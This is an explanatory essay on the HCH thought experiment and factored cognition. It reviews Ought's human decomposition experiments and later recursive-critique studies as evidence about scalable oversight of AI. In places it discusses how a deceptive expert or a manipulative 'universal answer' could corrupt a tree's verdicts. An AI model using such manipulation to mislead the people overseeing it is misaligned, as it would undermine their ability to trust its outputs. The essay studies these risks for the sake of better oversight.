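# What small human decomposition experiments can show about HCH

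## What is HCH, and which claims about it could an experiment test?

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI do what people want. In it, a person answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers any subquestion exactly as she would if she had the machine to help. This recursion produces an endless tree of copies of one person, each of whom thinks for a short while and passes on whatever she cannot finish. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first posted the idea in January 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) calls it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

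Nobody can build the whole tree, but people can build small parts of it. Between 2018 and 2020, the research group Ought ran small trees and chains of real workers to learn whether hard thinking can be split up this way. How much these experiments can show about an unbounded ideal depends largely on which claim about HCH we consider. People make several, and the same result can be highly relevant to one and barely relevant to another.

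### The definition, and where it needs care

Christiano's human has the name Hugh. Write H(q; M) for the answer Hugh gives to a question q when a machine M answers his subquestions. HCH is then a machine M for which

M(q) = H(q; M), for every question q.

M appears on both sides of this equation, so Richard Kennaway asked in the comments on Christiano's post how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh responds to a hard question by passing it to the machine, every copy of him inside the machine will do the same. Vaniver, another commenter, agreed that this strategy recurses forever without doing any work, but described others that finish. Hugh can answer the questions he is able to answer and split harder ones into parts. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. He can also attach a note saying how far down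 the tree the question has come, and a copy who makes no progress can report that.

Another commenter, cousin_it, worried that the equation might have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, a machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed, replying that unless every chain of subquestions ends, HCH has no unique definition even once H is specified, and someone has to rule out the bad solutions. If Hugh merely forwards each question to the machine, H(q; M) is just M(q), so every machine satisfies the equation.

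The finite tree has no such problem, because its definition starts from the bottom:

T₀(q) = Hugh's answer to q without help

T_d(q) = H(q; T_{d−1}), for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here d is the depth, the number of levels below the top question. Each worker's short piece of work is a node, and the number of subquestions each node asks is the branching factor. If Hugh's subquestions about q all run out within D levels, then every tree of depth D or more gives the same answer, and HCH gives that answer too. (This assumes that a copy who needs no help behaves the same whether or not help is available. Kennaway also asked whether the last Hugh in the line knows that he is the last, and it's a fair question, since a worker who knows that nobody stands below him may well work differently.)

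Another way to keep the tree finite is to cap the total amount of work. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a procedure f(x, n) takes a task x and makes at most n calls to a worker who has fifteen minutes per call. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how many of her remaining calls it may use, and any unused calls come back to her.

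In the plain version, a copy disappears once it has answered. Strong HCH, also Christiano's, lets Hugh ask the same copy a follow-up question and refer one copy to another. It does this with pointers, which are labels for data or agents that a worker can pass along without opening. Ought give the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which no one could read in fifteen minutes; with pointers, each worker opens only the part she needs. Ought also treat every state of an agent as saved, so Hugh can return to any earlier point in a conversation as often as he likes. Real people can't return to an earlier state, so Ought instead have a different person continue from the written record, which loses anything the previous worker had in mind but didn't write down. Strong HCH may therefore be able to do a task that workers fail at when they can't send follow-ups, so anyone reading an experimental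 result needs to know which version the workers were imitating.

### One question through two levels

Suppose someone asks Hugh, "The gearbox on my old hatchback has failed and the repair costs £1,000. Should I pay for it, or buy another small car for £5,000? I need a car for two more years."

In a tree of depth 0, Hugh has fifteen minutes to answer the question alone. In a tree of depth 2, he starts by sending subquestions to two copies of himself. He asks one, "What other repairs should I expect over two years on a hatchback that has done 95,000 miles, and what will they cost?" and the other, "How much value does a £5,000 used car lose in two years?"

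The copy with the repairs question doesn't know about the gearbox or the £5,000 car. He asks a copy at the bottom which parts usually wear out between 95,000 and 115,000 miles. That copy has nobody to ask, so he answers from memory that the clutch and the front suspension do. The middle copy can then ask what a garage charges for those two jobs. He is told £600 and £200, and reports £800 to Hugh at the top. The copy with the other question asks what a similar car sells for when it is two years older, is told £3,500, and reports a loss of £1,500. Hugh assumes the old car is worth almost nothing either way, so he compares £1,000 plus £800 for keeping it with £1,500 for replacing it, and recommends replacing it. The answer took six short pieces of work, and the copies at the bottom never saw the original question.

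Suppose the original question also mentioned that the garage fitted a new clutch last spring, and Hugh read this but didn't think to pass it on. Without the £600, keeping the car costs £1,200, so he should have recommended the repair. His advice was wrong even though the copies lower down all answered their own questions correctly. Ought describes a similar general worry, that a computation may fail because nobody sees the whole problem, even if nobody does anything that looks to them like a mistake.

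Hugh could have avoided this by following a different rule, such as including all the known facts about the car's condition in every subquestion about the car. In the rest of this discussion, a strategy is a set of such rules, covering when to answer and when to ask, how to split a question, how much context to send down, and how much to trust the answers that come back. Even with the same people, time and number of levels, success can depend on the strategy.

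### Why alignment researchers care

When a task has no answer key, the usual way to train an AI system is to have people judge its attempts, but this stops working once the attempts are too hard for them to assess. HCH offers a possible judge that is wiser than any one person in a hurry, though it is made up only of that person's own judgements. Iterated amplification is a training scheme meant to make such a judge practical. The first model is trained to imitate Hugh answering alone. Hugh then gets that model as a helper, and a second model is trained to imitate the two of them together, which is roughly a tree of depth 1. The second model becomes Hugh's next helper, and each further round adds a level. Hugh has to answer only a sample of questions in each round, so ten levels take ten rounds of training, whereas hiring people for ten levels would take a workforce that multiplies at every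 level. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide with which Christiano had no major disagreements, presents the wider research agenda as one of the most promising approaches to AI safety.

How faithfully a trained model would follow the tree is a separate question. Christiano defines HCHᴾ, a version that someone could build, as a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of HCH itself, and will generally predict less well but is easier to implement. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P. Christiano didn't know whether it would be as capable, but his intuition was that it probably wouldn't be, and that a variant trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the human's evaluation probably would. Rafael Harth, who wrote a long series of posts on the subject, pointed out in a comment that each further level needs its own training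 process, so reaching the true limit would take infinitely many.

The case for HCH depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can do hard thinking tasks by splitting them recursively into small pieces, each solvable without the wider context. If hard tasks can't be split this way, even a model that imitated the tree perfectly would not be much wiser than Hugh.

### Three claims inside the hypothesis

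The hypothesis is too vague to test as it stands. It doesn't specify which tasks it covers, how many pieces a task can be split into, or whether the top-level answer should be trusted. It helps to divide the hypothesis into three claims and to be precise about the order of "for every" and "there is" in each, because much of the disagreement about experiments is about that order.

Start with the **limit claim**. A natural way to put it is that for each question in some class there is a strategy and a depth such that a tree of that depth answers the question well. This wording has a hole in it. For any question at all there is a strategy which consists of writing down the right answer, even if nobody alive could tell you which strategy that is. To close the hole, the strategy has to come before the question:

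*There is a strategy such that, for every question in the class, there is a depth beyond which every tree that follows the strategy answers the question well.*

Ought aims to guarantee, roughly, that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, the system can reach that quality with a finite amount of computation. The same system has to work for every task, but the amount of computation can be as large as the task demands.

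The limit claim is nearly trivial for some classes of question. Ought observe that recursion and pointers together are computationally universal. Each worker could carry out one step of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. She would need to see only the current spot on the tape, and fifteen minutes would be ample. So if a known program answers a question, a large enough tree of patient and accurate people can answer it too, by carrying out the program's steps. Showing this takes no experiment, and it would not help with alignment. The claim is more interesting for questions that no known program answers, such as whether a contract is fair or where a long argument goes wrong.

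The **affordability claim** moves one phrase:

*There is a strategy, and a budget that someone could actually pay, such that for every question in the class a tree that follows the strategy within that budget answers well, or a model trained for no more than that budget answers as well as such a tree would.*

The limit claim lets the size of the tree depend on the question, so the tree can be absurdly large. The fixed-budget claim sets the budget first and requires every question in the class to fit within it. Letting the budget grow slightly with the length of the question, or requiring nearly every question to fit instead of every one, would change little. A tree of humans carrying out Turing-machine steps can satisfy the limit claim for arithmetic but fail the fixed-budget claim for work a firm needs within days. Iterated amplification needs the half of the fixed-budget claim that concerns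 trained models.

Then there is the **trust claim**:

*There is a strategy such that, for every question in the class and every depth, however large, no error and no persuasive message inside the tree corrupts the answer or makes it dishonest.*

A tree can report "we could not work this out" without violating the trust claim. The brainwashing universal answer would violate it, and so would a more ordinary accident in which a worker near the bottom returns something false and those above pass it on without checking.

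Each of the claims begins with "there is a strategy", but the alignment scheme needs a single strategy that makes the affordability claim and the trust claim true at once, for questions worth asking. Workers who answer "I don't know" to everything are perfectly trustworthy but no help, while workers who believe and act on whatever the workers below them send back may be capable but quite unsafe. In his original post, Christiano noted that a more guarded human makes the system less capable and more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent human could get a system that is both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

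### What an experiment gets to see

An experiment measures something much narrower, which is how well a specific group of people scored on specific tasks, given their training, interface and budget. Where the claims have "there is" or "for every", the experiment has only one particular choice of people, training, interface, budget or tasks.

A small experiment also departs from the definition of HCH in ways unrelated to its size. Its workers are different people rather than copies of one person, and they take time to reply, whereas helpers in HCH answer instantly. Ought considered a few ways to handle the delay. The experimenter could stop a worker's clock while she waits, but this gives her extra time to think, which breaks one of the project's central constraints. A fresh person could take over whenever a reply arrives, but then the previous worker's thoughts are lost except for her notes.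 Or the worker could write a simple program to combine the replies, but then she can't react to what they contain. Ought preferred using a fresh person, which is probably the right choice, but it means that a score from such an experiment partly measures how well strangers read each other's notes.

The gap matters most for depth. An experiment has a depth of perhaps two or three, and the limit claim implies nothing about depth three. The table gives invented numbers for the share of questions a tree answers correctly.

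| How answers improve with depth | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level halves the remaining failures | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | over 99% |
| The same, up to a ceiling of 90% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| No gain until the pieces are small enough | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | over 99% |
| No gain at any depth | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An experimenter who stops at depth 3 can't tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. If "well" means 95 per cent, the limit claim holds in the first and third rows and fails in the others. So a tree that improves at every level up to depth 3 may still level off below 95 per cent, and a tree that shows no improvement by then may reach it at greater depth.

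A simple example produces the pattern in the third row. Suppose a task needs 4,096 quarter-hours of thought, about half a working year, and every worker can split what she receives into two equal halves, which takes no time. The pieces shrink to a quarter of an hour at depth 12. At depth 3, the people at the bottom each have fifteen minutes to do 512 quarter-hours of work, more than three weeks' worth, so neither they nor the tree will produce anything useful. If each worker can ask ten subquestions instead of two, the same task fits at depth 4. The limit claim is true by construction in this example, and we should still expect flat failure at depth 3.

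To get a prediction from the limit claim, we have to add an assumption about how fast answers improve with depth. Suppose that if a tree is ever going to work, each extra level removes at least a fifth of the remaining failures. If 20 per cent of answers are correct at depth 0, then at most 80 × 0.8³, or about 41 per cent, should be wrong at depth 3, and at least 59 per cent should be right. An experiment that still finds 20 per cent correct at depth 3 refutes the combination of the limit claim and the assumption, but a defender of HCH can always keep the claim and give up the assumption.

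People hold views about the rate, though they rarely argue for them in detail. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. Christiano guessed that it was roughly as hard as going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that it's hard to know and that most people aren't so optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Nobody in the thread answered. An answer would have given experimenters something close to what they need, which is an account of what each level contributes that they could check at the two or three levels they can run.

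However deep the tree, a failed experiment can't refute the claim that some strategy works. That would require showing that every strategy fails, and an experiment tries only one or a handful. For example, the Hugh who forwards each question unchanged fails at every depth on every question he doesn't simply answer, but this doesn't show that thinking can't be divided. Real failed strategies are more sensible than his, so their failures count for more, but they are still samples from a very large space that nobody has mapped. A single tree that works, however, shows that some strategy can work on that question, with those people, at that size.

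This difficulty disappears if HCH is read literally. It is then defined by a particular person H, and the strategy is whatever H would in fact do. If H is an untrained volunteer with an hour's practice, an experiment on such volunteers tests their strategy directly. But few people care whether an untrained volunteer's HCH is wise. The difficulty returns for the question they do care about, which is whether there is some person, with some manual and some amount of practice, whose HCH is wise.

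The affordability claim is the closest to something an experimenter can measure, because it already includes a budget. An experimenter can choose a handbook for the workers, a budget of, say, 100 hours of work, and a class of questions, then test that version of the claim directly on a fair sample of those questions. The result won't show whether a better handbook exists. The trust claim covers trees of every depth, so one corrupted answer in a tree of depth 2 refutes it for the strategy used, but no number of clean answers in small trees can show that it holds in large ones.

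### Harth's version

Rafael Harth tried to make the hypothesis precise by putting these choices into the notation. In his comment on Christiano's post, he observed that HCH is a family of schemes, HCH with subscripts h and t, where h is the human and t is the time each copy has to think. He wrote that it is unclear whether any human exists for whom the scheme performs superintelligently with t set to an hour, and that this depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis. His fuller definition adds ℓ, the rules for messages between copies, such as their form and length, and Q, a set of questions. The hypothesis for (Q, h, t, ℓ) is that HCH with that human, time limit and message rules can solve every question in Q.

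Harth's definition lets people who disagree about "the" factored cognition hypothesis check whether they mean the same four things by it, and an experimenter can write down those four things before the experiment starts. Depth isn't one of them because Harth's trees are infinite, so the assumption about how answers improve with depth has to come from elsewhere. Harth considered the definition trivial. The hard part of HCH is choosing the subquestions, and his notation leaves that choice inside h, where it can't be analyzed mathematically.

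Harth got further with debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In his idealised version, one debater gives an answer and explains it with a list of statements that together imply it. The opponent picks one of those statements. The first debater must either explain that statement in the same way or stop and let the judge try to verify it. A statement is at level 0 if the judge can verify it directly, and at level k if someone can explain it using only statements from lower levels. Harth proved that, with debaters of unlimited ability, the honest side can win on a question exactly when the true answer is at some finite level.

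HCH has no matching theorem, because Hugh has to find the explanation himself rather than receive it from an all-knowing debater. Harth's example is the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which shows that you can use any finite set of primes to construct a prime that isn't in the set. A person with school mathematics can follow this, but many people who didn't know the proof would never think to ask for such a construction. So the tree may miss a good way of splitting a question even if every worker could handle the pieces. If an experimenter gives workers a ready-made split and they succeed, she learns that the pieces are small enough. To learn whether similar people would find the split themselves, she has to have them look for it.

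## What did the human decomposition experiments do and find?

Between December 2018 and January 2020, Ought reported on four experiments with people. In the first two, the workers had to work out how to divide a problem and solve the pieces themselves. In the third, a worker chose which questions to ask, but only had to pick between answers that better-informed people had written. In the fourth, someone else had divided the problem beforehand, and the workers only rated the pieces. The later experiments therefore provide less evidence about whether people can find a good way to divide a problem themselves.

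### Relay: ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran Relay, a game in which volunteers took turns working on a programming puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are more than 190 million, so the solver has to find a way to count them without listing them all, then turn that method into working code.

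The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes she had to stop, and someone who had not seen any of the work took over her notes and code. The relay ended when a player reached the right answer, which the Project Euler site can check automatically. Players could choose whether and how to divide the work. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if they were not required to ask and answer subquestions.

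Players solved 4 of the 40 problems they started. Ought counted 98 users, 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work. A later account of the same games gives 103 programmers and 48 hours, a difference too small to matter.

The 10 per cent success rate is less bad than it looks, because most problems got very little time. One of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, but fifteen problems got four turns or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes. A programmer working alone would also fail many of these puzzles in 40 minutes. Some of the players couldn't have solved them alone however long they had, so it's hard to tell how many failures came from dividing the work.

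A few relays came close. The 36 failures include a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, where 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million. Players finished another problem, Prize Strings, within three turns, each building quickly on the previous player's work.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count the numbers of up to 40 digits that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program had to track which digits a number had already used, but one line marked the first digit as unused instead of used. A program with this mistake would wrongly reject 9876543210 because it would never mark the 9 as used. The bug was still there when the last player stopped, and the people who ran the experiment thought it probably contributed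 to the failure. Someone with a whole afternoon might well have found it, but each player had only ten minutes to understand the problem, read the code and add something useful.

A relay is a chain in which each player inherits everything that came before, whereas HCH is a tree in which each person gets a self-contained question. One former relay player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes set out a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Such a job resembles a node in a tree, but relay players get one only if somebody happens to write it down.

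This also means 41 players in a row are not equivalent to 41 levels of depth. A longer chain adds to the total time spent on the problem, but it usually gives each new player more to read. In a tree, the amount each worker reads can stay the same however large the tree gets. Relay is more useful as evidence about handovers, which Ought's trees also depend on.

### Mosaic: reading questions in 90-second pieces

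In late 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, a web app that does enforce a tree. Seven to ten people took part in each. They came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Together, participants spent about 50 hours on the sessions, including some time discussing strategy.

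A participant in Mosaic saw one node, called a workspace, at a time. She could answer the question in it or ask subquestions, each of which opened a workspace for someone else. Suppose the SAT question is why the narrator of a story mentions a broken clock. The participant who gets this question might ask what happens in the paragraph where the clock appears, and separately what mood the passage has. Whoever gets the subquestion about mood doesn't know that the original question is about a clock.

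Ought initially expected a human manager to decide who should work on what, but this turned out to be too hard, so software did it instead. The software kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, divided the work evenly among the top-level questions, and made sure subquestions had ended before anyone returned to the question above them.

Each workspace also had a time budget. With six minutes, for example, a worker could think for a minute and a half and give two minutes to each of two subquestions, leaving 30 seconds to combine the answers. In six of the seven sessions, participants worked under time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace. The limits forced them to divide the work but also made them frantic, and Ought came to think that the rush might be making the problem unnecessarily hard. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each worker could read and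 write, for example to 400 characters, and letting workers take their time.

The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought reported no exact score and blamed the failures mostly on the one-hour sessions, since a tree needs far longer than one person does to answer the same question. It was confident that, with more practice and more time per question, the same people could learn to answer SAT reading questions reliably. That forecast may be right, but the sessions don't show it. Ought judged factored cognition in general to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and warned that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

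To save time, Ought added oracles to Mosaic. An oracle has all the background information and an unlimited budget, and answers a subquestion directly so that nobody has to build the tree beneath it. Ought used oracles for subquestions that it thought people could obviously answer by splitting them further, which lets a session reach the more doubtful parts of a tree within an hour. However, a correct answer at the top then depends on the assumption that ordinary workers would have given the same answers as the oracle.

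Ought described both Relay and Mosaic at this stage as "exploratory experiments", "not aimed at providing substantial evidence for or against the promise of factored cognition". They were meant to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, and Ought expected this work to continue for at least a few more months. We shouldn't treat 4 out of 40, or "a few" SAT questions, as a measure of how well people can divide up thinking, because Ought was still working out how to measure that.

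### The 2019 game: a judge, an honest expert and a liar

In March 2019, Ought switched from having trees of workers produce answers (factored generation) to having them judge answers (factored evaluation). For example, a worker in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the worker has to decide which of two answers proposed by someone else, "dog" and "cat", is better.

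There were four reasons for the change. If experts can already give good answers, it's wasteful to rebuild those answers out of small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. Factored generation had turned out to need extremely large trees for any interesting task. And a judgement is more useful than a demonstration for training a model that can't copy people perfectly, because it shows which of two imperfect attempts is better.

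The last reason makes the experiments more like using HCH as a judge in training. In Ought's June 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the two competing answers represent two samples from a language model, and the judge's choice is the reward that trains the model. The talk treats this as effectively the same scheme as iterated amplification, with reinforcement learning used to train each new model.

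The game needed a judge who knew less than the people she was judging, so Ought used short texts that the judge couldn't read in full. A typical question was what a reviewer for the music magazine *Pitchfork* thought of an album. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. The judge didn't know which expert was honest and could read at most 650 characters.

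The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question started a new round of the game, in which both experts answered and a different judge chose between their answers, asking further questions if necessary. A branch ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking anything. The experts could argue however they liked, but they could not lie about what the text said or where a quotation appeared in it. Without this rule, the malicious expert could have invented evidence at every level, and the judges would have had nothing reliable to check it against.

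The talk's example is a round about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One expert says that it could have worked and the other says that it couldn't. The judge, who has never heard of the project, asks for the best argument that the first answer is better than the second, and then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about the argument's strength and the two experts' replies to it. She asks a question of her own, which goes to a third judge in the same way, and so on. With luck, the questions eventually become narrow enough for a judge to answer one from the few lines she sees.

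The game is harder than HCH because a liar answers every question alongside the honest expert, whereas Hugh's copies don't try to deceive him. It therefore bears on the trust claim more directly than Relay or Mosaic did. But it is also easier, because the judge sees the honest expert's answer at every step and only has to recognise it, while Hugh has to find his own. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so a tree's verdicts are useful only if they are right much more often than that.

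By October 2019, more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week between them. Ought said then that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even on these reading questions. To show that, it needed judges to choose the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. Ought gave no success rate, so the lack of a demonstration after several months of play doesn't mean that judges usually lost.

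Participants hadn't developed good general strategies just by playing, so Ought decided that its own staff would devise the strategies from then on and test them a layer at a time. Individual judges made careless mistakes that could decide a whole tree, so Ought planned to use ensembling, giving the same piece of work to several people and combining their answers. Trees also often grew too large to finish. Ought responded with a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This brings the game close to Harth's idealised debate.

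### Claim trees: rating one step of an argument

The last of the four, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, is the only one with detailed scores. Ought no longer let the judge ask questions. Instead, an expert wrote a whole argument in advance, and each participant rated one step without seeing the other steps.

The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a root claim about it that they considered either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

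Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with up to 200 characters each of supporting quotations and rebuttal. At depth 2, participants judged the steps of the argument separately. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with all the subclaims and any rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim would be if every subclaim were true.

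At least four people rated each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their ratings and passed the step if that figure exceeded a chosen threshold. For example, if four people give a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile of their ratings is 17.5 per cent. An argument passed only if all its steps did, which makes this a weakest-link rule.

One of the arguments, in slightly simplified form, supported the claim that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

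- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This makes five steps, one for each subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root claim. A participant who rates the second subclaim sees a few lines from the review and decides whether they criticise Chinese Communism. She doesn't know that anyone is asking what the reviewer was glad about.

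The root claim is false. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people, and wasn't talking about its politics. The root claim doesn't follow even if all four subclaims are true, because none of them establishes which aspect of the film the reviewer wanted people to see. Only the people rating the final step could have noticed this.

Suppose four people rate the final step at 40, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and the 25th percentile of their ratings is compared with a threshold of 50. (The ratings are invented, but Ought used this percentile and threshold when it looked into its errors.) The 25th percentile is 55, so the step passes, and if the four subclaims also pass, the tree accepts a false claim. If the first two people had been more suspicious and said 10 and 40, the 25th percentile would have been 32.5 and the whole argument would have failed.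 In the actual experiment, the judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review.

Ought built 51 of these trees and restricted its main analysis to the 49 in which every step had at least four ratings. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Participants made 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where trees averaged about four steps. The table compares the verdicts with the experts' view.

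| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that are true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

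The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include the two trees that Ought left out at depth 2. This makes little difference to the percentages.

Accuracy rises with depth, starting from 0.55 at depth 0. That is only slightly above the 0.51 that someone would score by rejecting every claim, and at depth 0 the rule rejects nearly all of them. When participants had to guess from the root claim alone whether it was true, they got 20 of 51 right. This low score was desirable because it meant they couldn't rely on general knowledge about films and had to use the evidence in the tree.

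The main gain is in the number of true claims accepted, which rises from 2 to 9 to 10 as depth increases. Even at depth 2, the tree rejects 14 of the 24 true claims, partly because Ought cared most about not accepting false ones. At each depth, Ought chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. At depth 2, these were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23, so a single participant who thought a step very unlikely was almost enough to get the argument rejected. Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave considerably worse results.

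Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones. But a depth-1 tree has only one step, so it doesn't divide the judgement into parts. Several people rate the tree, but they all judge whether the same quotations support a claim. The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 therefore shows only that people do better when they see evidence than when they see none, which was not in doubt. Only the comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 tests whether dividing the judgement helps, and the difference there was one more true claim accepted and one fewer false claim accepted. Ought said that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

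The comparison was also slightly unfair to depth 1. People rating the last step of a depth-2 tree could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, compared with 400 characters in total at depth 1. Some of the extra text was uninformative standard wording, but any advantage it gave would have gone to depth 2, which still didn't do clearly better.

The choice of claims is a separate problem. Ought's own employees, who knew what the experiment was for, wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. People checking claims in real life can't choose ones that fit neatly into four short subclaims, so performance on ordinary claims could well be worse. Some participants also rated several steps of the same tree, which may have given them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought asked people whether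 this had affected them and dropped the ratings of those who said yes.

The study's most solid positive result is probably that people who each see a single step of an argument can sometimes pick out the bad step, when a well-informed person has laid out the argument. Nine of the false claims had at least one step whose 25th-percentile rating fell below 25 per cent, compared with one of the true claims. However, most false claims had no step rated that low.

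### What came after 2020

Ought hoped to go on to depth-5 trees and to claims about whole collections of books, but it doesn't seem to have published such a study. Ought's page *Factored Cognition*, which lists the project's results, has only two later entries, both from September 2022. They are a software library for programs that combine many calls to a language model, and a tutorial on writing such programs.

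No one else appears to have published, between 2021 and October 2026, an experiment with a recursive tree of people who each see only their own piece of a problem, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. Researchers still interested in decomposition could now put models in the nodes, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. For example, EleutherAI's *factored cognition* describes using decomposition to help GPT-3, a language model from 2020, do arithmetic tasks that it couldn't otherwise do. Such work can show whether splitting a problem helps a particular model, but a model may fail at a node for reasons that wouldn't affect a person.

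*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the oversight techniques that nobody has yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks researchers to test oversight methods with human participants where language models aren't yet capable enough to carry them out, and suggests using small trials to work out the design.

Some later human experiments study related questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each participant judges a single debate, and no one passes a subquestion to another judge. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) analyses how 806 people chose subgoals while planning routes through a network. It is relevant to how people instinctively split up a task, but each participant split the task for their own use and could see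 all of it.

Of the later experiments, the one in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a tree. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom labelled data for a living, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Two people first answered a question and wrote out their reasoning. A critic then read the question and both answers and gave their own answer. At the next level, someone read the question, the two original answers and two critiques, then gave their own answer. Each person had up to 20 minutes per question.

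An answer at this second level takes five pieces of work, so it should beat one person's answer. It is fairer to compare it with a majority vote among five people who each answer alone, or with a vote among first-level critics that takes about the same amount of work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | One person | Vote of five people | Vote of critics | Critique of critiques |
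|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The critique of critiques beats a vote of five people on every set, but its lead on figure puzzles is a single question, since each set has 64 questions and each question is worth about 1.6 percentage points. Compared with the vote of critics, the second level of critique gains fewer than three questions on every set and none on Chinese reading. Most of the benefit seems to come from having somebody compare two answers at all. Wen and colleagues tried a third level on two of the sets. It reached 67.2 per cent on English reading and 93.8 per cent on mathematics, compared with 63.0 and 91.2 for votes among second-level critics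 that took similar effort.

This procedure is recursive and people did all the work, but it isn't a finite version of HCH, because every critic sees the original question and everything written about it. A third-level critic reads six earlier pieces of work, and a tenth-level critic would have to read twenty. Mosaic and the claim trees were built to make people do part of a task without knowing what the task was, and no critic here has to do that.

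The same people also judged answers and critiques that AI models wrote for harder questions, where the third level of critique did not help. When the larger of two Qwen models wrote the mathematics answers and critiques, people judged correctly 68.8 per cent of the time at the first level, 70.3 per cent at the second and 65.6 per cent at the third.

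## How quickly does the cost of a tree put large cases out of reach?

Experiments with people have stayed at two or three levels, largely because the number of workers grows so quickly with depth. Each new level of a tree has several times as many workers as the one above it, so a group that can run dozens of two-level trees may struggle to pay for a single tree with ten levels.

### Counting the nodes

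Suppose every worker asks b subquestions, down to depth d, where the workers answer without help. There is one node at the top, b on the next level, b² on the level after that, and b^d at the bottom. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

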